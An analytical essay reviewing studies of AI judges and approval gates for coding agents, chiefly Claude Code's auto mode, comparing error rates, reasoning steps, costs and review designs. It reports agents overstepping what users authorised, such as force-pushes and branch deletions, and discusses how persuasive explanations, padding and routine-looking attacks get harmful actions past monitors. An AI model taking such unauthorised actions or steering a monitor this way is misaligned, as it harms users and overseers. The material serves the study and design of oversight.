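Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared judging procedures to see which was least affected by irrelevant cues. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In most experiments, one model wrote two summaries of the same document that differed only in wording. Two people each checked 100 pairs. One found no clear winner in 94 and the other in 92, so a good judge should usually call a tie.

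The judges used three procedures:

- **Direct:** the judge names the better summary, or a tie, and briefly explains why.
- **Criteria:** the judge does the same, but the prompt tells it to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence lock:** the judge first writes notes on each criterion, backed by quotations. It cannot revise them afterwards, and it must score and rank the summaries from the notes alone.

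Tapwal and colleagues first showed the judges pairs of summaries without labels. They then labelled one summary as written by an AI model and the other as written by an older kind of program, swapped the labels, and finally tried meaningless badges. Without labels, the direct judges split their choices fairly evenly. With the first set of labels, three of the five chose the summary marked as AI-written all 1,000 times. After the swap, all five still chose that same summary, now labelled as the older program's, more often than they had without labels. Adding labels changed the verdicts, but the judges were not simply following what the labels said.

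In another test, the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text. They measured the effect with an anchoring index, the share of verdict changes that went towards the padded summary. If 5% of verdicts moved towards it and another 5% towards a tie, the index would be 0.5.

| Procedure | Anchoring index | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that favoured the padding |
|---|---|---|---|
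| Direct | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Criteria | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Evidence lock | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

Working through criteria seems to have made the judges more susceptible to padding, perhaps because a list of criteria gives them more ways to praise it. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone produced nearly the same pattern. But the index exaggerates the difference because it doesn't account for how many verdicts changed. In percentage points, the judges that used criteria were only a little worse than those that judged directly.

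More seriously, Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the comparison, and the judge models were small. The criteria prompt they print has judges give the verdict before the explanation, so those judges may not have worked through the criteria before deciding. If so, the comparison didn't test reasoning that comes before the verdict.

The good result for the evidence lock also needs care, because a judge that always answered "tie" would have resisted every cue. The judges using the lock called 82–94% of the unlabelled pairs ties. This was usually correct, but a useful judge must also recognise when one option is better.

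### What locked notes leave out

In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested evidence locking on pairs of answers where people had preferred one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with reasoning on, each judged 1,500 pairs in both orders under four procedures, for 24,000 verdicts in total. The token counts below are for Claude.

| Procedure | Claude's agreement with people | GPT-5's agreement with people | Tokens per verdict |
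|---|---|---|---|
| Explain and choose | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Record evidence and choose in one call | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Record evidence, then choose from the record alone | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Record evidence on each answer separately, then choose from the records alone | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

The procedures that used the most tokens gave the worst results. Asking the judge for evidence did no harm, but making it decide from its notes alone lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, compared with recording evidence and choosing in one call. The confidence intervals clearly exclude zero. Deciding from notes alone also made verdicts more likely to change when the two answers swapped places.

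The locked version added a call, froze the notes and hid the original answers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The most likely explanation is that the notes left something out and the second call couldn't check the original answers. In the branch example, the notes might list each branch and its last commit but omit that the user never mentioned the server, and a judge working only from the notes couldn't know that.

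Singh's result is compatible with Tapwal and colleagues' result, since notes that leave out padding can also leave out something important. An operator could get some of the benefit by keeping a fixed record for later audits while letting the judge reread the original request before it decides. Another option is to fix the questions instead of the answers. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes an essay-marking system that sets its checklist and rules of evidence in advance and uses them unchanged for every essay. This would prevent a judge from choosing criteria to suit its verdict.

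### When the judge reads someone else's reasoning

At a gate, the judge may also read the agent's explanation of why an action is safe. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps a judge spot mistakes. The judge saw a factual question and a model's answer, with or without the reasoning that led to it, and had to say whether it was sure the answer was correct. The table shows the share of wrong answers that judges approved, calculated from the published results.

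| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B, alone | Answers by Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, alone | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The small judge was much easier to fool when it saw the reasoning. Seeing the weaker model's reasoning helped Claude catch more errors, but Claude also rejected 44% of that model's correct answers, up from 9%. The stronger model's reasoning misled all three judges.

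Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o, as the judge, had approved 48.6% of all answers without these sentences and approved 18.4% with them. When the same sentences came at the end, it approved 39.2%. Because the sentences had no bearing on the answers, these drops show that it was relying heavily on how smoothly the argument read.

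A plausible explanation can have this effect even if it isn't written to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can process images and text. A plain, plausible explanation made them reject wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often, and one written to persuade had about the same effect (12.5 points). Judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they themselves had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was attached, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty.

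Tu and colleagues told their judges to answer without reasoning, so their experiment can't show whether a judge's own reasoning would protect it. The judges in *Tampered ML* did reason, and they still sometimes accepted a proposal's justification for its flaw.

### Reasoning that does change the answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can affect an answer even when it leaves out an important influence. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Each hint pointed to an option the model had not chosen without the hint. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time.

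They then measured the hint's direct effect on the answer separately from its effect through the reasoning. In the first test, the model saw the hint but kept the reasoning it had written without it. In the second, the model no longer saw the hint but kept the reasoning it had written after seeing it. With the professor hint, the reasoning in the second test made the hinted answer more likely for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though it never mentioned the professor. Part of the hint's effect therefore came through the reasoning, and in some cases this part was larger than the direct effect.

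This is a good argument against the claim that unfaithful reasoning has no influence on the answer, but it doesn't show that the influence is beneficial. In this case, the reasoning passed on the effect of a hint that was often wrong. Similarly, a judge's reasoning can decide its verdict by leading it from an agent's confident tone to an approval.

As in the earlier comparisons of judges, reasoning helps most when the model has steps to check. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, the answers to logic questions were the hardest to predict in advance, and reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on them from 65.4% to 89.6%. It changed no model's accuracy by more than three points on questions about whether a social action is acceptable. The branch deletion involves both kinds of question. The judge can check whether a branch is on the shared server, but whether "clean up" covers deleting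 it is closer to a question of acceptability, where longer reasoning may add little.

Reasoning before a verdict can also make a judge more consistent. When Feng and colleagues removed the explanation their judges normally wrote first, most became less consistent, although the strongest models did about as well or improved on difficult pairs.

### Which steps, and in what order

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of the verdict and the critique. Two open models, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specified criteria. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate method in five of eight settings. This may be because a weak judge writes a poor critique and then follows it.

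Verdict-first judges also marked criteria as met more often, including when they weren't. At an approval gate, that would mean more false approvals, which might outweigh the higher overall accuracy. Their critiques supported their verdicts more consistently in seven of eight settings, as one would expect if the judge wrote the critique to fit the verdict. A log in which the reasons match the verdicts therefore doesn't prove that the judge used those reasons to decide.

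Once a judge has stated a verdict, further reasoning seldom reverses it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that small open judges began with one verdict and reasoned their way to the other on at most 5.5% of pairs. Many of the first verdicts were presumably right, so this rate doesn't measure how often the reasoning failed to correct a mistake.

The content of the steps matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that judges were more accurate in seven of eight settings when they assessed each criterion in a separate call. Assessing all the criteria together made the smaller judge more lenient.

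None of these experiments varied the number of steps while keeping their order and content the same. Still, Singh's longest procedures did worst, and Zhang and colleagues changed the results by reordering the same two steps. An operator should probably decide what the steps are for before deciding how many to require. For the branch deletion, the judge could write the review described earlier before reading the agent's explanation, then give its verdict with the request, its notes and the explanation in view. The judge could still misread what the user consented to, as Anthropic's judge sometimes does in auto mode.

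An operator comparing verdicts with and without the minimum number of reasoning steps could add two checks. The first is to pad the agent's message, which should not change the verdict. The second is to replace a local branch with one that colleagues use, which should change an approval to a block. This second check is needed because a judge that blocked everything would pass the first. If the extra reasoning doesn't improve the judge's results on either check, it is probably only making the explanations longer.

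## Should the extra deliberation come before approving or before blocking?

A second review can correct only the verdicts it covers. Reviewing approvals again can catch dangerous actions but may also stop good ones, while reviewing blocks again can allow good actions but may also allow dangerous ones. Auto mode, the approval gate in Claude Code, gives the second review to blocks, which is the reverse of requiring minimum deliberation before approval. Anthropic has published error rates for each stage.

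### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode lets some actions through without consulting a judge, including file reads and most edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to an AI judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier. In March 2026 the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The judge first makes a quick check, reading the user's messages and the agent's actions and answering yes or no in a single token, without reasoning. Its instructions are to "err on the side of blocking". If it approves the action, the action runs at once. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, then either confirms the block or releases the action. Only the final instruction differs between the two checks, so the second is a fresh reading.

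In the branch example, the quick check should flag the deletion, and the reasoned check would then assess whether "clean up old branches" covers the server. If the quick check missed the problem, the deletion would go ahead with no written reasoning.

A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and prompts the user.

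### What the reasoned check changed

Anthropic tested the gate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped what an employee had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside.

| Error | Quick check only | Quick check, then reasoned check |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False approvals, 52 overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
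| False approvals, 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check could not have reduced false approvals, however good its reasoning, because it never sees an action that the quick check approved. Recall, the share of dangerous actions that a check catches, fell from 93.4% to 83% on the overeager actions, so InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* is wrong to report that escalation "improves recall for edge cases".

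The reasoned check was still good at distinguishing harmless actions from dangerous ones. It released about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the quick check had flagged, or 95%, but only about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged synthetic ones. A merely lenient check would have released harmless and dangerous actions at similar rates.

The drop in false rejections also makes auto mode much more usable. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions on average with the quick check alone, compared with about 5,000 with both checks.

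Whether the drop in false rejections justifies the extra false approvals depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 20 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, the reasoned check prevents about 808 false rejections and adds about 2 false approvals, which is worthwhile if one false approval is as bad as 100 false rejections. If 200 in 10,000 are dangerous, it prevents 794 false rejections and adds about 21 false approvals, which is not worthwhile under the same assumption.

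The figures for overeager actions are imprecise. The 17% is nine of 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic also tuned the quick check to catch more dangerous actions on its overeager test set, which may have made the 6.6% too low and exaggerated the increase to 17%. The increase was similar in the synthetic cases, though, where false approvals roughly tripled.

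These figures also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the instructions changed too. The quick check's instructions favoured blocking and the reasoned check's did not, so the milder instructions may explain some of the released actions. Instructions can have a large effect, as when a strict prompt made one small judge reject many more correct answers after it reasoned. Anthropic could separate the two effects by testing a reasoned check that favours blocking and a quick check that does not, but it has published neither test.

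### Reviewing approvals instead

When the minimum deliberation step comes before approval, initial blocks are final and every initial approval gets a second review, which can uphold or withdraw it. This is the reverse of auto mode.

Anthropic's figures put limits on how the same two checks would perform in the mirror design, which approves an action only if both checks approve it. Auto mode blocks an action only if both checks block it. In the mirror design, all of the quick check's false rejections would therefore stand, and the reasoned check could only add to them. At best, it would catch all of the quick check's false approvals.

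The table also includes a simpler rule, in which the reasoned check alone decides on every action. The reasoned check approved 10.4% of all the overeager actions after the quick check had flagged them, so this rule's false approval rate would be at least 10.4%. The rate would reach 17% if the reasoned check also approved every overeager action that the quick check had missed.

| Rule | False approvals (overeager actions) | False rejections |
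|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode: block only if both checks block | 17% | 0.4% |
| Mirror: approve only if both checks approve | 6.6% or less | 8.5% or more |
| Reasoned check alone, on every action | 10.4–17% | 0.4% or more |

These limits follow from the published rates, so they share the uncertainty of a 52-case test, but they suggest that making this judge reason before every approval would not by itself bring false approvals close to zero. The mirror design makes fewer false approvals mainly because it keeps all of the quick check's blocks. As a result, it also makes at least 21 times as many false rejections as auto mode.

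Whichever verdict is final at the first stage needs to be reliable. Auto mode's quick check leans towards blocking because its approvals are final. An operator building the mirror design, where quick blocks are final, should choose a quick check that leans towards approving.

As an invented example, suppose such a check approves 30% of dangerous actions and blocks only 0.3% of harmless ones. The reasoned check then withdraws 85% of the false approvals and 1% of the correct ones. False approvals would fall from 30% to 4.5% of dangerous actions, while false rejections would rise from 0.3% to about 1.3% of harmless actions.

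Shared errors would limit the benefit. If both checks make the same mistake on half of those false approvals, at least 15% of dangerous actions will still get through. Anthropic's account of its misses suggests one possible shared mistake.

### Noticing the danger but accepting weak consent

In most of the false approvals that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger, such as deleting something or overwriting shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes awaiting review), and the judge took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, the judge treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

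These misses probably come mostly from the reasoned check, since the quick check leaves no reasons to examine. If so, written reasoning did not prevent them. More reasoning might lead the judge to question the consent, but it might also help the judge build a better case for accepting the consent. Anthropic tried changing the prompt and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Choosing what to show the judge raises a similar difficulty. Auto mode hides the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, partly so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve. When Anthropic included them, the judge did worse on the overeager test set. False approvals were lowest when the user's messages were hidden too, since the judge couldn't be misled by weak consent, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

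Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the judge might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs or restart services. Each prompt came with a list of what the user had authorised, and the environment also contained similar targets that the user had not authorised.

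The judge reviewed 160 actions. It approved 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%). On branch deletions, the closest match to the running example, it approved 17 of 22 unauthorised actions and blocked 2 of 10 authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases near the limits of what the user had authorised. They used another AI model to label the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The results also don't separate the quick check from the reasoned one. Still, they suggest that consent is hard to judge and that the judge's strictness doesn't solve this, since the judge wrongly approved many actions and wrongly blocked many others.

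Anthropic has since changed the rule for consent. *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's current documentation, requires a user who wants to clear a block to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch, and the approval covers only one action unless the user says otherwise. This change gives the judge a clearer test rather than adding deliberation. No published figure isolates its effect, and the default judge is now a different model, Claude Sonnet 5.

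### Improving both errors at once

A second review of only approvals or only blocks can't reduce both wrong approvals and wrong blocks, but better evidence can. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 102 pairs of tasks, each containing one dangerous task and one harmless one. The user's request and the command were identical within each pair, and only the code that the command ran differed. For example, a command to remove temporary build files might delete only those files in one project but also delete the source code in another.

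An AI judge decided whether each command could run. The experimenters varied what it could see, from the command alone to the whole conversation. In one version, the model also wrote a prediction of what the command would do, based on the command and the files it mentioned. In another, the software ran the command in a sandbox and gave the judge a short report of what happened. If the judge blocked the command, the software undid the changes.

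| What the judge saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Writing a prediction before the verdict is much like adding a reasoning step. It reduced harm, but the judge still blocked most of the harmless twins because its predictions remained uncertain. Showing the judge the actual effects removed nearly all of those false rejections and kept harm low.

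The result held only partly for a weaker judge. When it saw the effects of a trial run, its false rejections fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Wu and colleagues also designed these tasks so that the danger wasn't visible in the command, which favours their method. A trial run is unsuitable for effects that the software can't undo, such as deleting branches on a real server, unless the sandbox imitates the server.

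Anthropic's auto mode now also checks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it, and passes the result to the judge. In a test with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic strengthened the judge mainly by giving it more information about the project and its surroundings. The miss rate on synthetic dangerous actions fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not report how often the judge wrongly blocked safe actions in this test, so some of the improvement could have come from the judge being stricter.

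The judge in OpenAI's gate reasons about every request it receives, so deliberation comes before both approvals and rejections. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists harms similar to those that auto mode targets, including leaked data, misuse of credentials and irreversible destruction. On the tests described earlier, the false approval rate was 9.7% and the false rejection rate was 0.9%.

These figures can't show which design is better, because OpenAI's dangerous cases were synthetic and its judge sees only requests to leave a sandbox, while Anthropic's 17% comes from real incidents. Trębacz and colleagues report that stronger models did better in their tests at both spotting risk and understanding what the user wanted. Switching to a stronger model could therefore reduce both kinds of error, which changing the order of the checks can't do.

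### Compared with human approvers

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to review most commands before they ran. This was the human version of requiring deliberation before every approval. Users accepted 93% of the prompts in the March 2026 figures and 97% in the August figures. Most commands are harmless, so high acceptance doesn't prove carelessness, but an experiment that Anthropic reported in August provides better evidence.

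A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

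The experiment also shows roughly how much a human review of auto mode's approvals would catch. Auto mode approved 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those, or about 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been independent of the judge's. A reviewer who saw only occasional prompts might do better than these testers, who had to click through many.

The testers worked in an artificial project with little to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting their own work. The results also don't include how many harmless commands either side blocked, so some of the gap may reflect strictness rather than better judgment.

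People can be more critical when they review something larger. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. Still, it suggests that asking people for fewer, more substantial decisions could work better than requiring them to review every command.

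Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database.

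This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode's blocks make a session more likely to be flagged, the auto mode group will contain more sessions in which nothing harmful happened, and its rate will look lower.

The grading model also had to decide whether the user had really asked for the harmful action, which is the same question that auto mode's judge gets wrong in most of its misses. A grader that accepts the same weak consent would leave those cases out of the count. This would favour auto mode, because its judge's misses are often cases where consent looks convincing to a model. Human graders who don't know which mode each session used could check for this error on a random sample that includes unflagged sessions.

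## Is a minimum for every case better than extra scrutiny for doubtful ones?

Auto mode uses selective escalation, which means it reasons only about actions that a quick first check flags as doubtful. A universal minimum would make the judge reason before every approval. Most actions are harmless, so the judge would reason far more often, and the rule is worthwhile only if it catches enough extra mistakes to justify the added reasoning.

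### What each rule costs

Auto mode's quick check flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so the judge had to reason about 850 of them. If the judge had to reason before every approval, it would reason about at least 9,150 actions, or all 10,000 if it also reasoned about the flagged ones.

The cost and time estimates here assume that the judge reads a 20,000-token transcript for each action and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 70 tokens a second. Anthropic has not published such figures for auto mode. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $10 per million tokens written. Rereading is much cheaper because Anthropic designed the reasoned check to reuse almost all of the quick check's prompt, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. For Sonnet 5.5, the reduced price has been $0.10 per million tokens since October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform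 release notes* (2026). The quick check costs the same under both rules, so the table leaves it out.

| | Reason about flagged actions | Reason before every approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned judgments | 850 | 9,150 |
| Tokens written | 1.7 million | 18.3 million |
| Cost of writing | $17 | $183 |
| Cost of rereading | $2 | $18 |
| Total waiting time | 7 hours | 73 hours |

The universal rule costs about $183 more per 10,000 actions, or just under two cents per action. This cost depends heavily on the model. At Anthropic's listed prices, writing the 18.3 million tokens would cost about $9 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $732 with Claude Fable 5.2.

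The delay is harder to dismiss. In a session with 200 such actions, selective reasoning would delay the agent by about 8 minutes and the universal rule by about 87. That may not matter overnight, but it would matter to a programmer who is watching. Operators can shorten the wait with Fable 5.2's fast mode, which writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

### A router that learns when to reason

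*Reasoning Is Not Free* proposes a more general selector than auto mode's quick check, a router called RACER that decides whether a judge should reason about a case or answer directly. It is designed to get as many correct verdicts as possible while keeping average token use within a budget. The budget is measured relative to a direct verdict, so a budget of 4 allows an average of four times as many tokens as answering directly.

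To train the router, the researchers had a judge compare 40,000 pairs of answers, both with and without reasoning. They recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it used. The router is a small neural network that receives a numerical representation of the question and the two answers, and outputs a probability of using reasoning. During training, it earns credit for correct verdicts and pays a price, λ, for tokens. The price rises when spending exceeds the budget and falls when there is money to spare. The router therefore learns to favour reasoning when

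expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost.

The question about why Mars looks red should fail this test because the judge gets it right either way, while the problem about how many times 7 divides a product should pass.

A router trained on one mix of cases can fail on another, either by choosing the wrong mode more often or by using too many tokens because the new cases need longer reasoning. RACER guards against this by training for the worst mix within a set distance of the training data. Its accuracy estimates give extra weight to cases the judge got wrong, and its token-use estimates give extra weight to cases that used many tokens. *Reasoning Is Not Free* tested the safeguard on token use by training on material where reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as direct judging, then switching to material where it used 4.7 times as many. The router with this safeguard consistently stayed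 within its token budget but was less accurate than versions without it.

The table compares accuracy on three public test sets, with relative cost in brackets. The main tests used only the accuracy guard.

| Judge | Never reasons | Router decides | Always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning version of it | 67.3% (1) | 80.9% (2.9) | 79.9% (4.1) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% (1) | 72.2% (3.6) | 78.4% (19.1) |
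| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% (1) | 85.8% (3.4) | 86.5% (6.3) |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% (1) | 90.0% (3.9) | 87.9% (6.4) |

With three of the four judges, the router was nearly as accurate as always reasoning, or more accurate, at roughly 55–70% of the cost. It can be more accurate because reasoning sometimes turns a right verdict into a wrong one. The smallest Qwen judge lost six points because its reasoning was so long that the budget covered only about one case in seven. The Qwen figures come from separate experiments that may have averaged the test sets differently, so small gaps mean little. The Llama comparison is cleaner. Reasoning about randomly chosen cases with Llama gave 76.1% accuracy at a cost of 3.2, so the router's choice of cases accounts for several points.

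Asking the judge whether it needs to reason did not work. All three Qwen judges answered yes more than 99% of the time, which amounts to a minimum for every case.

Adapting the router to an approval gate would take some work. It counts every wrong verdict equally, but an operator would want to give false approvals more weight. It was also trained on thousands of labelled cases, and Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions has only 52.

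### Cascades mostly save money

A cascade is a simpler way to select cases for extra scrutiny. A cheap judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for every case, and a more expensive judge takes over when the score is below a threshold. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades using verdicts they had already recorded on nine sets of human-rated material. The first judge was either Jev or Perplexity's Decider, both of which return only probabilities.

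A cascade with Jev first matched the best ordinary AI judge for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets, and a cascade with the Decider first did so on six.

The cascades added little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch set Jev's threshold on half of the material and tested it on the other half. The largest gain over the best single judge was 1.5 percentage points, and the cascade did worse on six sets. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight and the ordinary judges at high reasoning effort, the largest gain was 2.7 points.

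A cascade also depends on the first judge's confidence being lower when its verdict is likely to be wrong. On a set of essays by language learners, Jev's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The cascade could then match the best judge only at 99.8% of that judge's cost. Before relying on the first judge's confidence, an operator should therefore check on labelled cases that it tends to be lower for wrong verdicts.

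### The best case for a universal minimum

Extra scrutiny for doubtful cases misses any mistake that the selector does not flag as doubtful, such as a dangerous action that auto mode's quick check approves. A minimum for every case would at least give the judge another chance to catch it.

The rubric experiments suggest that a minimum for every case may correct few of the most confident errors, because the ordinary judges repeated nearly all of Jev's. More expensive models from the same companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's and 79.8% of the Decider's. But these judges were marking material such as essays and chatbot replies, and a gate's quick and reasoned checks may share fewer errors. Anthropic could measure this by running the reasoned check on dangerous actions that the quick check approves. It would need a larger test set, since the quick check approved only three or four of the 52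 overeager actions.

An attacker can also make a harmful action look routine. If only flagged actions receive careful reasoning, the attacker needs to fool only the quick check. After Anthropic gave auto mode's judge more information in the test with Apollo Research, Apollo tried a second set of synthetic attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The judge caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which suggests that reasoning length was not its only weakness. Anthropic does not say how many of the attacks passed the quick check.

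Another test compared auto mode with OpenAI's gate, whose judge reasons about every request it receives. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol behind OpenAI's gate. This is weak evidence about selective reasoning because the agents differed too much. Without a gate, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

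A fixed rule is also easier to audit, because an inspector can search the log for approvals without a completed review. With a selector, the inspector must also check how well it finds doubtful cases, and check again when the mix of cases changes. The router needed a special guard against such changes, so this burden is real. No experiment has measured how much a simpler audit helps, and a log can show a completed review for every approval even if the reviews had no substance.

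The strongest argument for a minimum on every case is that a rare mistake can be extremely costly. In one incident at Anthropic, auto mode flagged commands that would have torn down hundreds of processors during training runs. A rule that wastes two cents on each of thousands of harmless actions could pay for itself by preventing one such loss.

### When another round pays for itself

An extra round is worth buying when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its compute, its delay and the good actions it wrongly blocks:

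q × d × H > m + w + (1 − q) × k × R

Here q is the chance that an approved action is harmful, d is the chance that the extra round catches it, and H is the harm it would do. On the other side, m is the cost of compute, w is the loss from waiting, k is the chance that the round blocks a harmless action, and R is the loss from blocking it.

A reasoned check of an action that the quick check has approved costs about 2 cents with Sonnet 5.5. Suppose the half-minute delay costs another 10 cents, and the check blocks 1% of harmless actions. If each false rejection costs $1, since it usually means one retry, that adds an average of 1 cent per harmless action. The right side is then about 13 cents. Suppose also that the check catches 20% of the harmful actions that reach it.

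If 20 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, as in the earlier example, auto mode's quick check would let through about one dangerous action in every 6,900 approvals. The table applies the rule to two branch deletions, using invented dollar amounts for harm.

| | Local branch with a copy on the server | Only copy of a colleague's work |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the approval is wrong | $20 | $5,000 |
| Harmful approvals needed to break even | 1 in 31 | 1 in 7,700 |
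| Expected harm prevented, at 1 in 6,900 | 0.06 cents | 14 cents |
| Cost of the extra round | 13 cents | 13 cents |

The extra round is clearly a waste for the reversible deletion, even if nobody is waiting, because the compute and false rejections alone cost 3 cents, more than the round saves. For the irreversible deletion, the round saves slightly more than it costs, and it would save far more than it costs if waiting were free. But if the check caught only 4% of the remaining mistakes, about the share of Jev's most confident errors that the ordinary judges did not repeat, it would not be worth 13 cents.

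Selective escalation applies the same test to each action separately, using that action's estimated q. A universal minimum makes sense when even the safest-looking action passes the test, which can happen when the harm is severe enough. For a possible loss of $10 million, the break-even point is one harmful approval in about 15 million, and no cheap check could show that an action is that safe.

But if a round catches nothing, d is zero, so the left side is zero no matter how severe the harm. A large H also makes other safeguards easier to justify, such as a backup or a human decision, which may prevent more of the harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

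### Options in between

An operator can set the minimum according to the stakes. Auto mode already does something similar by letting file reads and most project edits skip the judge. It also has a category of actions that the judge is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside. An operator could add a category of irreversible actions that always require a reasoned check, even if the quick check approves them. If these made up 5% of the quick check's approvals, the judge would reason through roughly 1,310 of every 10,000 actions. This would cost about $29, compared with $201 under the universal rule. Sorting by type of action is harder to manipulate than sorting by how safe an action looks, although an innocent-looking command can still run destructive code.

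Another option is to reason further about a case only when judges disagree, since agreement among models is a useful sign that a verdict is stable. Using Haiku 5.5 as a second quick judge on 9,150 transcripts would cost about $18. If it objected to 5% of the approvals, reasoning about those would add about $10. The two quick checks could run at the same time, so most actions would be delayed almost no longer than with one. But this approach would miss any mistake that both judges make.

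Finally, an operator can re-review a random sample of approvals afterwards. This is too late to stop the approved actions, but it can show how often the gate fails, and an agent cannot predict which approvals the operator will check. Since nobody is waiting for the result, the operator can use batch processing, which Anthropic sells at half price. On the same assumptions, each re-review with Sonnet 5.5 would cost about 3 cents, including reading the transcript again.

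No published study appears to have tested random re-review at an AI approval gate. Finding rare errors this way requires a large sample. If one approval in 6,900 is dangerous, a sample of 200 has only about a 3% chance of including one. For the irreversible deletion, the extra round breaks even when 1 approval in 7,700 is dangerous. To be 95% confident that the actual rate is lower, an operator would need to review about 23,000 approvals and find none dangerous, which would cost about $690. The reviewer would also have to recognise the gate's mistakes. A copy of the same judge could repeat them and make the gate look safer than it is, so people or a different model should check at least part of the sample.
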